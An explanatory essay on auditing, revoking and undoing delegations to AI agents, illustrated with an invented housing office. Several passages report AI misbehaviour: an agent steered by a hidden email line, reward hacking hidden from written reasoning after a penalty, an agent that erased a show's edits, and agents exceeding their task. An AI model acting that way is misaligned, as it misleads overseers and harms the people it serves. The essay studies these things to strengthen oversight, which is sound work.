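Programmers often connect log entries with a trace, a number attached to one request and passed to every program it sets off. Traces record what caused an action, not who authorised it. One delegation can produce dozens of unconnected traces if the agent retries failed calls or queries several systems at once, and a single trace can cover more than one delegation when an agent passes work on. Session numbers have much the same weakness.

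### Attaching the delegation to each action

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is to record the delegation when the action happens. They put a gateway, a program that relays calls, between the agents and their tools. It has four jobs:

1. It gives each delegation an identifier, tied to the authenticated person who made it and the time.
2. It attaches the identifier to every call made under that delegation. If an agent delegates further, the new identifier refers back to the old one.
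3. It translates each tool's own terms into a few common verbs, such as read, write and share.
4. It marks a call as unbound if it arrives without a delegation.

With a gateway, the entry for 9:02 would name the task, A or B. The gateway has to assign the identifier itself, because a manipulated agent could claim whichever task allowed the action. This is harder when one agent works on both tasks, because an agent with two tokens can present the wrong one. The office would do better to run each task as a separate process with its own token.

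To test how well actions could be grouped by delegation without the identifier, Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with many overlapping tasks and retries. Grouping by trace recovered 6 per cent of a typical delegation's actions when agents queried several tools in parallel, and 4 per cent when they made many retries. Grouping by time recovered all of a typical delegation's actions, but when agents delegated to other agents, it left a median of 10,856 possible groupings.

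Combining the two methods also recovered all of a delegation's actions in the typical case. This result is less impressive than it seems because the researchers measured how many of the delegation's actions each method found, but not how many unrelated actions it included. A method that put the whole log into one group would get a perfect score on this measure.

The researchers acknowledge that the gateway scored perfectly "by construction", because the correct answers came from its own records. The simulation is therefore evidence of how guesswork performs under stress, not of how a gateway would perform in an office. A small trial with real tool calls suggests that the method adds little storage or delay. The average entry grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and 95 per cent of calls took less than 0.3 milliseconds longer.

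A gateway misses any call that goes around it. If a technician gives the ordering agent a direct login to a contractor's website, the gateway won't record those orders. If the tool is on the office's inventory, the office might notice that it has no recent entries. The identifier also doesn't show that anyone wanted the action. The agent had the hallway repainted because of a hidden line in an email, and that job would appear under delegation 2026-14, just like the boiler.

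### Linking records across organisations

The city's gateway also covers only the city's own systems, while the contractor and the bank keep their own logs. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to link such records. In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the user cannot find out which of the three agents was at fault and whom to ask for a refund.

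They propose four types of record, shown here with invented entries for the housing office:

| Record | What it covers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What the user asked for or approved | The head of housing tells the sorting agent to deal with urgent heating faults |
| Delegation | Who passed which authority to whom | The sorting agent lets the ordering agent spend up to 450 euros on request 4417 |
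| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | The head of housing cuts the sorting agent's limit from 500 to 300 euros |
| Action | What happened, where it took effect | The purchasing system accepts an order for 450 euros |

Each request carries a shared set of identifiers, including those for the whole task, the previous event, the party acting and the party it acts for. Each organisation records its own part of the task, and an auditor combines the records afterwards.

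Authorisation records matter because an agent's limits change. Suppose an agent's approval limit was cut to 300 euros at noon on 11 January. An auditor who replays the changes in order can see that a 450-euro approval at 11:40 was within the limit and one at 12:20 was not. A list of current permissions would show only the 300-euro limit, so both approvals would look wrong.

The design does not rely on the agent's honesty, because the purchasing system records the order as it arrived, whatever the agent wrote about it. A record can also include an attestation of which software was running and how it was configured, and an independent log can confirm that the record existed at a certain time. None of this helps if the contractor refuses to record what happened on its side, or if all the parties collude.

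Linked records also reveal more, because the number that lets an auditor follow a repair from tenant to bank lets companies along the way trace part of the repair's path. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list of earlier parties with an opaque code whenever a request leaves an organisation. They would also let the independent log store only a digest of a conversation.

The document is an early draft of an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed it. Version 01 is dated 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027 unless someone renews it. Its field names are placeholders, and it lists the detailed formats as future work.

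*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another Internet-Draft, specifies a concrete format with twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's version, the type of action and its outcome. But none of these fields identifies the delegation or the person who made it. Unless an office gave each task its own session, it could follow the format exactly and still be unable to tell whether the agent read the health note for task A or task B.

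The format's rules on timing are more useful. The entry for a refused action must be written before the action would have run. High-risk systems under the EU AI Act would need one entry before any payment, external change or further delegation, and another afterwards. An entry written only afterwards cannot prove that a check took place before the payment. The pairs also help auditors with breakdowns, because an authorisation without a result means that the agent crashed or the later entry is missing.

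### Hash chains

Logs of this kind are worth little if the office can quietly rewrite them. Most proposals prevent this with digests, also called hashes, in much the way Git protects a project's history. Let r_i be the i-th entry, H a digest function such as SHA-256, and || the joining of two texts. Starting from a fixed value h_0, the log calculates:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and a manager changes entry 600 from 480 euros to 450. That changes h_600, which goes into h_601, and so on up to h_1000. An auditor who has the original h_1000 repeats the calculation, gets a different result and knows that someone has altered the log.

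The auditor must have received h_1000 from somewhere else, though, because a manager who controls the whole log can change entry 600 and recalculate everything after it. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-designed genetic sequences, points out that deleting entries from the end is simpler. The first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so deleting the last 50 entries leaves a valid log of 950. The auditor therefore needs the number of entries as well as the last digest. If the office sends both to the city's auditor at midnight, nobody can alter that day's entries unnoticed afterward, but a manager can still do so before midnight.

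Tenants may have a right to have personal data erased, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can change. *aiAuthZ* (2026) chains digests of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the office can erase a message without breaking the chain. Sharif's format replaces the whole entry with a marker, which breaks the link to the next entry. The marker therefore also stores the old entry's digest, and the checking software has to accept the break. An insider could use this to remove an awkward entry under the pretext of a privacy request, although the marker would show that an entry had been there.

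### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the last digest in a chain, an auditor needs every entry that follows it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs. With four entries:

- d_1 = H(r_1), and likewise for d_2, d_3 and d_4
- d_12 = H(d_1 || d_2) and d_34 = H(d_3 || d_4)
- root = H(d_12 || d_34)

To prove that r_3 is in the log, the office hands over r_3, d_4 and d_12. The auditor calculates d_3 from the entry, then d_34, then the root, and compares it with the root the office published earlier. The auditor doesn't have to see any other tenant's messages. Two digests are enough for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a proof for one of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries takes 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. According to *Right to History* (2026), which uses such a tree for AI agents, a similarly short proof can show that an older version of the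 log is the beginning of the newer one.

Browser security already uses this. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs in which anyone can look for certificates that should not exist. Anyone with a signed receipt from such a log can later demand proof that the entry is there, and a log that cannot supply it has failed.

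The housing office could give tenants the same kind of receipt. With one, the tenant whose radiators were "a bit cold" could prove that the office had accepted her message, even if the message never reached the log.

### Missing and false entries

Without such a receipt, she has no mathematical way to check for events that nobody logged, because digests protect only the entries in a log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a working system of this kind, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

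*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. The log's hash chain flagged none of them, since a false entry fits into a chain as well as a true one. A log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

The same paper points out that proving compliance takes more evidence than proving a violation. One authenticated order for 900 euros proves that an agent broke a 500-euro limit, provided the auditor also has a complete list of the permissions in force. But a thousand orders under 500 euros do not prove that the agent kept to the limit, because an order over it may not have been logged. To support a claim of compliance, the auditor needs independent records in which any violation would have appeared.

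The housing office has several ways to check an agent's record of purchases. If the ordering agent's log contains 312 orders in January and the purchasing system's contains 315, somebody has to explain the difference. The office can also compare the log with contractors' invoices and bank statements. It has fewer ways to check actions that affect nobody outside the office. When an agent opens a health note or puts a request at the bottom of the queue, only the city's own systems can record it. Those systems should at least write to a log that neither the agent nor the team running it can edit.

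An independent recorder can still record a false statement. If the agent reports that it has telephoned a tenant, the gateway will record that report accurately even if the agent never made the call. Only the telephone system or the tenant can confirm the call.

### Reasons the agent gives

AI agents often write out their reasoning before they act. That reasoning may differ from what led the agent to act, so a record that files it as the reason for the decision may be wrong.

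Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides evidence for this. It examines a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (getting a good score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms connected with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

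Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

Not penalizing a model for mentioning cheating may not be enough to keep its written reasoning accurate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports on openly available models that learned to cheat in training. When the training also included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, they cheated while their written reasoning described solving the problem properly. That penalty did not single out mentions of cheating.

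Both results come from training experiments, and neither gives a rate for agents at work in an office. They do suggest that an admission in an agent's explanation is worth investigating, though the absence of one proves very little. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts. Sharif's format would make it difficult to look for admissions, because it stores only a digest of the reasoning. An auditor could use the digest to confirm that a text is the original, but only if someone had kept the text elsewhere.

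An auditor can test an agent's explanation by running the agent again with one fact changed. Suppose the agent wrote that it had ranked a request low because the tenant reported only "a bit cold". The auditor changes those words to "freezing". If the request still ranks low over many runs, the stated reason was probably not the real one. The test requires the same version of the agent with the same settings, which the supplier may no longer offer.

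None of this shows why the head of housing delegated the work, and the agent's reasoning doesn't either. A person has to write the reasons down, ideally when they sign the delegation, because they know their reasons then and cannot yet adjust them to fit the results.

Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample delegation record lists the two parties, the scope and an expiry time, but not the reason for the delegation. One more line giving the reason, or a reference to the impact assessment, would be enough. When one agent delegates to another, there may be no person present to give a reason, so the head of housing should record at the outset why the sorting agent is allowed to delegate.

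### Who reads millions of entries

If the housing office receives 200 requests a day and the sorting agent takes 40 steps on each, the log grows by 2.9 million entries a year. At ten seconds an entry, reading them all would take about 8,100 hours, or roughly five full-time staff, which is more than the two clerks the office plans to use if it replaces the agent.

Auditors can read a random sample instead. If a share p of decisions is faulty, a sample of n decisions contains at least one faulty one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including a fault that affects one decision in a hundred, but only a 3 per cent chance of including one that affects one in ten thousand, which would be about seven requests a year. Sampling is therefore likely to miss rare mistakes, even serious ones. The office should take extra samples where a mistake would do the most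 harm, such as among low-ranked heating complaints in winter.

Finding rare events requires searching the logs, which is easier when every entry has the delegation's identifier. Mishra and Sharad estimate that typical questions take 6 to 14 steps of matching and joining in ordinary logs, but 1 to 3 with the identifier. An auditor could ask which files an agent opened under delegation 2026-14, which other agents took part, and whether anything left the city.

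Software can also watch for an agent going beyond the task it was delegated. In one example, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales figures, then a table of employees' pay, and then posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. Each step might go unnoticed among thousands of others, but when the steps are grouped under one delegation, the pay table stands out as a new kind of material that nobody had approved for the task.

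An auditor who searches one delegation at a time can miss a job that someone has spread over many small delegations that each look harmless. Auditors should also search by person and, in a housing office, by address, which would reveal a 1,400-euro repair split into three. Kühlewind and Birkholz list a common search interface for auditors as optional future work, so for now each organisation has to build its own.

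Summaries save the most time but need the most care, because an AI system that describes a month's work in a page may leave out the one entry that mattered, and the reader cannot tell. Ordinary software can reliably count orders, overrides and refusals. Each statement in an AI-written summary should link to the entries behind it, so that an auditor can check some of the statements. Summarising is also a delegated task and needs its own record.

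An auditor with only an hour should probably start with the entries marked unbound, which record agent actions that the office cannot connect to any delegation. A well-run system usually has far fewer of these than other entries.

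## Taking a delegation back

Suppose the auditor's hour turns up forty orders that the invented housing office cannot connect to any delegation, and the head of housing decides to take the whole arrangement back. People who call a delegation "reversible" may mean that the office can end the agents' authority, that it can undo what they did, or that its staff can do the work again. Each of these acts needs its own record:

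| Act | Record it needs |
|---|---|
| End the authority | Every credential in use, including those that agents passed on |
| Undo the effects | What each action changed, what was there before, and who has relied on the change since |
| Return the work | How to do it by hand, who still can, and why the office delegated it |

An office can manage one of these and fail at the others. A technician can disable the agents' credentials in minutes, but the contractors still have the forty orders, and another 200 repair requests arrive the next morning.

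### Ending the authority

An expiry date ends authority without anyone having to act. The sorting agent's credential expires on 28 February 2027, after which the purchasing system will reject it. Until then, the credential keeps working even if it is misused. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a design that shortens this period. Credentials lapse all the way down a hierarchy of agents unless the parent regularly proves that it is still running. If the parent crashes, legitimate work stops too. An office might accept that for payments but not for urgent heating repairs.

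An office can end authority early with a revocation list, which services check before they accept a credential. Every macaroon in the housing office's chain carries the identifier "delegation 2026-14", so the purchasing system can block both agents by listing it. This would also block the head of housing's own macaroon, which has the same identifier, so the city would have to issue a new one. The list has no effect on a contractor's website that doesn't check it.

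An office can also receive several true confirmations and still draw the wrong conclusion, as Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain. In a housing version of their example, the ordering agent reserves money for a job and leaves the order in a contractor's queue. The head of housing then shuts everything down:

| What the office sees | What it proves | What can still happen |
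|---|---|---|
| The agent's program has stopped | That one program has ended | Another program carries out work it passed on |
| A service confirms the cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to cancel | The underlying work finishes anyway |
| The token is on the revocation list | Services that check the list refuse the token | Credentials derived from it, and orders already accepted, go through |

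All three confirmations can arrive while the order waits in the queue. As a remedy, Zhu and Wang propose retiring the authority centrally, putting a barrier at every service that could still act on it, and accounting for every message in transit between services. If a service cannot supply the evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success. In their small simulated test, three runs that relied only on cancellation or central revocation let an already scheduled action through, while two runs that added the barriers blocked it.

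What revocation can prevent depends on how far an action has got. Revoking a delegation stops the AI from reading tenants' files in future, but stopping a submitted order takes the contractor's cooperation, and nobody can recall a message the recipient already has. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* adds the case of an order that timed out. Revocation blocks a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded, so the office should keep the 450 euros reserved until the contractor confirms whether it did.

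### When a shared agent still has authority from someone else

Now suppose the ordering agent also buys repairs for the city's schools. If the head of housing withdraws its authority, it should stop ordering for flats and carry on ordering for schools. Let G be the graph of all current delegations and e the link that the office withdraws. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose their authority as:

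lost(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents with an unbroken line of valid links to a person or organisation entitled to delegate. The ordering agent still has such a line through the schools department, so it is not in the lost set.

Simpler methods can revoke too much or too little. Software that revokes everything below the withdrawn link would shut down the ordering agent and stop the school repairs. Software that checks only the city's own systems would miss a scheduling agent at a contractor, even if that agent's only authority came from the housing office. Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of multi-agent programs, and their method preserved the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another valid line of authority. Revoking everything below the link would have cut off the agent in all of those cases. The researchers chose the programs, so the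 results show that the method works but not how often organisations share agents.

When two withdrawals are made on the same day, the software has to remove both links before checking what remains. Suppose housing and schools both withdraw. If the software checks each request alone, it finds the other line of delegation still in place each time, and the ordering agent keeps an authority that nobody grants any more.

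An agent that keeps some of its authority after a withdrawal can also continue work it began under the withdrawn authority. If the ordering agent keeps a general right to place orders, it could use the schools' authority to finish a job for housing. Zhu and Wang therefore let a shared agent continue only after it has explicitly switched to an authority that does not depend on the withdrawn one. Liu and colleagues' formula assumes that one valid line of delegation is always enough, so a city that requires two managers to approve a delegation would need a different rule.

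### Undoing what the agent did

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) argues that an office can restore the earlier state exactly only if three conditions hold. Somebody must have recorded that state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the power to write it back without asking anyone else. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log can satisfy only the first condition.

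The obvious tool for taking a delegation back is a snapshot, a saved copy of a system at one moment. It helps only if someone has made one and the agent cannot delete it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and erased months of work.

Restoring a snapshot also erases whatever people did after it was taken. If the office restores Monday's queue on Thursday to remove the agent's changes, it loses three days of clerks' corrections too. *EvoUndo* (2026) measured this on 300 tasks that required undoing one change and keeping a later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time. Saving only the values that the unwanted change had touched succeeded in all 300 cases when the later change was elsewhere, but in 159 when both had changed the same part. A restored snapshot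 can also bring back authority that was meant to lapse, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns, so the office should check the revocation list again after any restoration.

Databases avoid some of this with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. But a boiler repair takes days, and a transaction that long would tie up records that other people need. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting long work into a sequence of short transactions, each with a compensating transaction. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions run to amend the steps that were completed.

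Suppose T1 reserves the money for a boiler, T2 orders the part and T3 books the fitter. If T3 fails for good, the system runs:

T1, T2, C2, C1

C2 cancels the part before C1 releases the money, because releasing the money first could leave the city with a part it cannot pay for.

Compensation offsets an action without erasing it. The supplier may charge a cancellation fee, and the Robodebt repayments went to people who had already spent years without the money. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a trip with a refundable flight hold, a hotel that charges for cancellation, and a confirmation email that nobody can take back. It lets such effects become final only when the agent's work has reached a point where that is safe. The housing office could do the same by having its agent write to the tenant only after the fitter has accepted the job.

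### From GoEX to measured recovery

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply these ideas to AI agents. It argues that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check a proposed action, especially if the proposal is code. An agent could therefore act first, provided a person could undo the result or knew in advance how bad it could be.

GoEX can undo an agent's actions in two ways, reversal and versioning. In a reversal, a language model writes a second action that undoes the first, and the system can test both on a small copy before relying on them. With versioning, the system keeps the old state, or holds a database change open until the user accepts it. Versioning guarantees that the change can be undone but slows other users down, while a reversal is only as reliable as the model that wrote it. When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits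 the damage through permissions, such as letting an agent read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues described the design but did not measure how often its undo worked.

Later researchers did measure recovery, with mixed results. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran office tasks in pairs, once normally and once with a fault in which the service made a change but its confirmation never reached the agent. Recovery meant finishing with nothing missing and nothing done twice. Two small open models completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7 per cent of the tasks they could do. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better, recovering in about 21 and 22 per cent of cases when they simply tried again.

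The timing of the fault made a large difference. The table gives the two newer models' combined recovery rates on four tasks that the researchers could interrupt at any stage:

| When the fault struck | Trying again | Checking first, then trying again |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Halfway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

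These tests measure repair after a fault rather than the withdrawal of a whole delegation, but the confirmation of a refund can also be lost, and an agent that simply tries again may pay the tenant twice. Having every service recognise and refuse repeated requests worked best, raising recovery in the main test to 97 per cent with no duplicates. An office choosing a purchasing system should therefore probably care more about whether it blocks duplicates than about which model the agent uses.

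*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies sagas to agents. The software logs every tool call, pairs it with an opposite, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and runs the opposites in reverse order if the task fails. In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent then had to cancel the other two. RAC left a clean state in two of three runs, compared with one for a rival system and none for ordinary agents. With a stronger model, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the results do not suggest that better models alone will solve the problem. RAC also assumes that a tool without a known opposite has no side effects, which is wrong for a tool that sends letters.

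An agent's work is easier to undo when it works only on files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved matching copies of an agent's working memory and its files, so that the agent could return to an earlier point when it got stuck. With both models tested, agents completed more engineering tasks this way than by continuing or starting again. The system cannot undo anything outside the agent's own folder, such as a message to another service.

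Sometimes an office wants to undo a change to the agent itself. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) found that restoring a saved copy of an agent's instructions brought back its old behaviour, within a margin of one task in twenty. When a model had to write an undo without seeing the old instructions, the old behaviour did not return. This is a reason to keep every version of the sorting agent's instructions, although neither method can take back answers tenants have already received.

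### Which of the housing office's actions can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi's conditions help to sort the agents' actions, but the result depends on when somebody notices the mistake:

| Action | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a reply to a tenant | Erasable: delete the draft | Irreversible once the tenant has read it |
| Approves a repair | Erasable: withdraw the approval before anyone orders | Compensable: cancel the order and pay any fee |
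| Pays a contractor twice | Compensable: reclaim the money | Irreversible if the contractor has gone bankrupt |
| Puts a heating request at the bottom of the queue | Erasable: move it back up | Irreversible: the tenant has spent a week in the cold |
| Sends a health note to a manufacturer | Irreversible | Irreversible |

The queue is the easiest entry in the table to restore but may do the most harm, so the office should check it as well as payments. Reading a health note looks harmless in a log because it changes no data, but the agent can then pass on what it has read, and nobody can undo that.

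People disagree about such classifications. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list puts 115 of 536 common agent tools in the class that is hardest to reverse. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the list, and 67 were stricter. Part of the disagreement was over whether a change is harder to reverse if an outsider might have noticed it. The housing office should write down its own answer to that question before it needs one. It should also have people plan how to repair any serious mistake, since *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that unaided agents produced slow and unsafe fixes.

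### Returning the work to people

According to the housing office's record, two clerks will take over the sorting. If each clerk works seven and a half hours a day, they would have four and a half minutes for each of the 200 daily requests. That might be enough to read a message and give it a priority, but not to telephone a tenant whose message is unclear.

The original reason for the delegation shows whether even this is realistic. In the fuller version of its impact assessment, the office recorded that it had tried to hire two more clerks but could not fill the posts. If that is still true, the plan relies on people the office cannot hire. A new manager who read only "clerks take over" would not notice the problem.

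Skill is harder to check than headcount. Clerks who have spent two years accepting the agent's recommendations may no longer know which boilers fail in frost or which tenants don't complain until the flat is freezing. New clerks may never have sorted a request. The office could have clerks sort one day's requests each month without seeing the agent's ranking. That would keep them in practice, show how long the work takes, and give the auditor a comparison that the agent has not influenced. It would also take staff time every month for a benefit the office hopes never to need, so it would be easy to cut.

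Some officials say such cuts have already gone too far. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". According to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), he added that agents should have minimal privileges and should run without a person only where the agency has a strong risk framework, has analysed its networks and has a good "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its own systems and the internet. This was one official's view, and a customs official at the same event favoured keeping humans involved.

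Rojas's conditions would limit what a faulty agent could damage, but they would not provide anyone to do its work. An agency without enough people to review an agent's output probably doesn't have enough to replace the agent either, because reviewing a recommendation usually takes less time than producing one.

The public figures give little indication of how often agencies take work back. According to FedScoop, roughly 9 per cent of the uses in the 2025 US inventory are retired, but that total does not separate pilots that ended on schedule, tools replaced by another AI product, and tasks that staff now do by hand. Agencies had until April 2026 to make high-impact uses comply or stop them. Some removed the high-impact label around that time, but FedScoop gives no example of an agency that switched a system off. An order to stop is a weak threat when the agency has no other way to do the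 job, and relabelling the system then becomes tempting.

### Whether small hand-overs add up

One office that cannot resume its sorting has a local problem. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many such hand-overs could cost humanity its influence over society, without any AI system seizing power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and cooperate.
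2. AI can replace this participation bit by bit. Each replacement makes sense to whoever chooses it, and competitors who refuse fall behind.
3. As institutions depend less on people, people lose the means to correct them, such as quitting, striking or declining to carry out an order.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that need few workers can use their wealth to shape laws, for example, and those laws can then favour more automation.

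Voters can replace a council, and the council can order the city to stop using the agents. That legal power is much weaker if the city has nobody left to do the work, because the council would then be choosing between the agents and no repairs.

A better objection is that machines have replaced enormous amounts of labour since the eighteenth century, while ordinary people in many countries gained the vote and much else. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that displaced workers moved into jobs that machines could not do, which may not happen again if AI can do nearly all jobs. Past automation cannot settle whether AI will be able to do that many.

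AI can also increase people's influence. A tenant with a good AI assistant can write a complaint that cites the right law, and an auditor with one can search millions of log entries for the pattern behind the complaint. The effect of delegation also depends on which tasks are handed over, not only on how many. A thousand agents that sort repair requests do not change the council's elections, but a single agent that decided which complaints the council hears could matter a great deal. The argument seems most convincing for work that lets people notice and correct mistakes, such as auditing, hearing appeals and reporting news, and much less convincing for routine work that an office could resume within a week.

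A delegation can shift from carrying out a task to governing without anyone changing the software. An AI agent that sorts repair requests is carrying out a task while the head of housing sets the rules and can give the work to clerks. If the clerks have gone and nobody remembers why heating counts as urgent below 16 degrees, the agent in effect decides who waits for heating repairs. Keeping people in charge therefore requires limiting AI to tasks and also keeping the staff and knowledge to act on a decision to stop. Those who favour lasting delegation can fairly answer that a better decision-maker should not lose its role merely because people want to be able to take the work back. That would be a strong point if outsiders could verify that the system was better and would stay so, which is difficult even for a tool that ranks repair requests.

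### What an end date would change

Most delegations to software continue until somebody stops them, but one with an expiry date ends unless somebody signs a renewal. Australian councils that must review their delegations every year already do something similar for human office-holders.

The housing office's delegation expires on 28 February, during the heating season. If the agent stopped that night, the next morning's requests would go unsorted, so a manager would renew almost any delegation. The office could move the expiry to the end of May and hold the review in mid-January, when it can compare December's repair times with the four days it had promised. The review would need the results of the clerks' monthly practice day and a list of orders that nobody could connect to the delegation. Someone other than the agent's daily manager should have the power to refuse renewal.

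Reviews can become a formality too. A city that had to review a hundred systems every year would hold about two reviews a week, and tired reviewers would start copying last year's answers. It could instead hold reviews every six months for systems that take irreversible actions and every three years for a tool that only sorts internal email. A change of supplier, model or spending limit should bring the next review forward.

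Setting an end date for a delegation does not reverse an order already made or train a clerk to take over the work. In some reviews, the office will find that the reason for the delegation no longer applies or that the agent has missed its target, but that it has to renew the delegation anyway because nobody else can do the work. The office should then record the lack of a replacement as the reason for renewal, with a name and a date, so that the council can see what it would have to pay for before it could refuse the next renewal.
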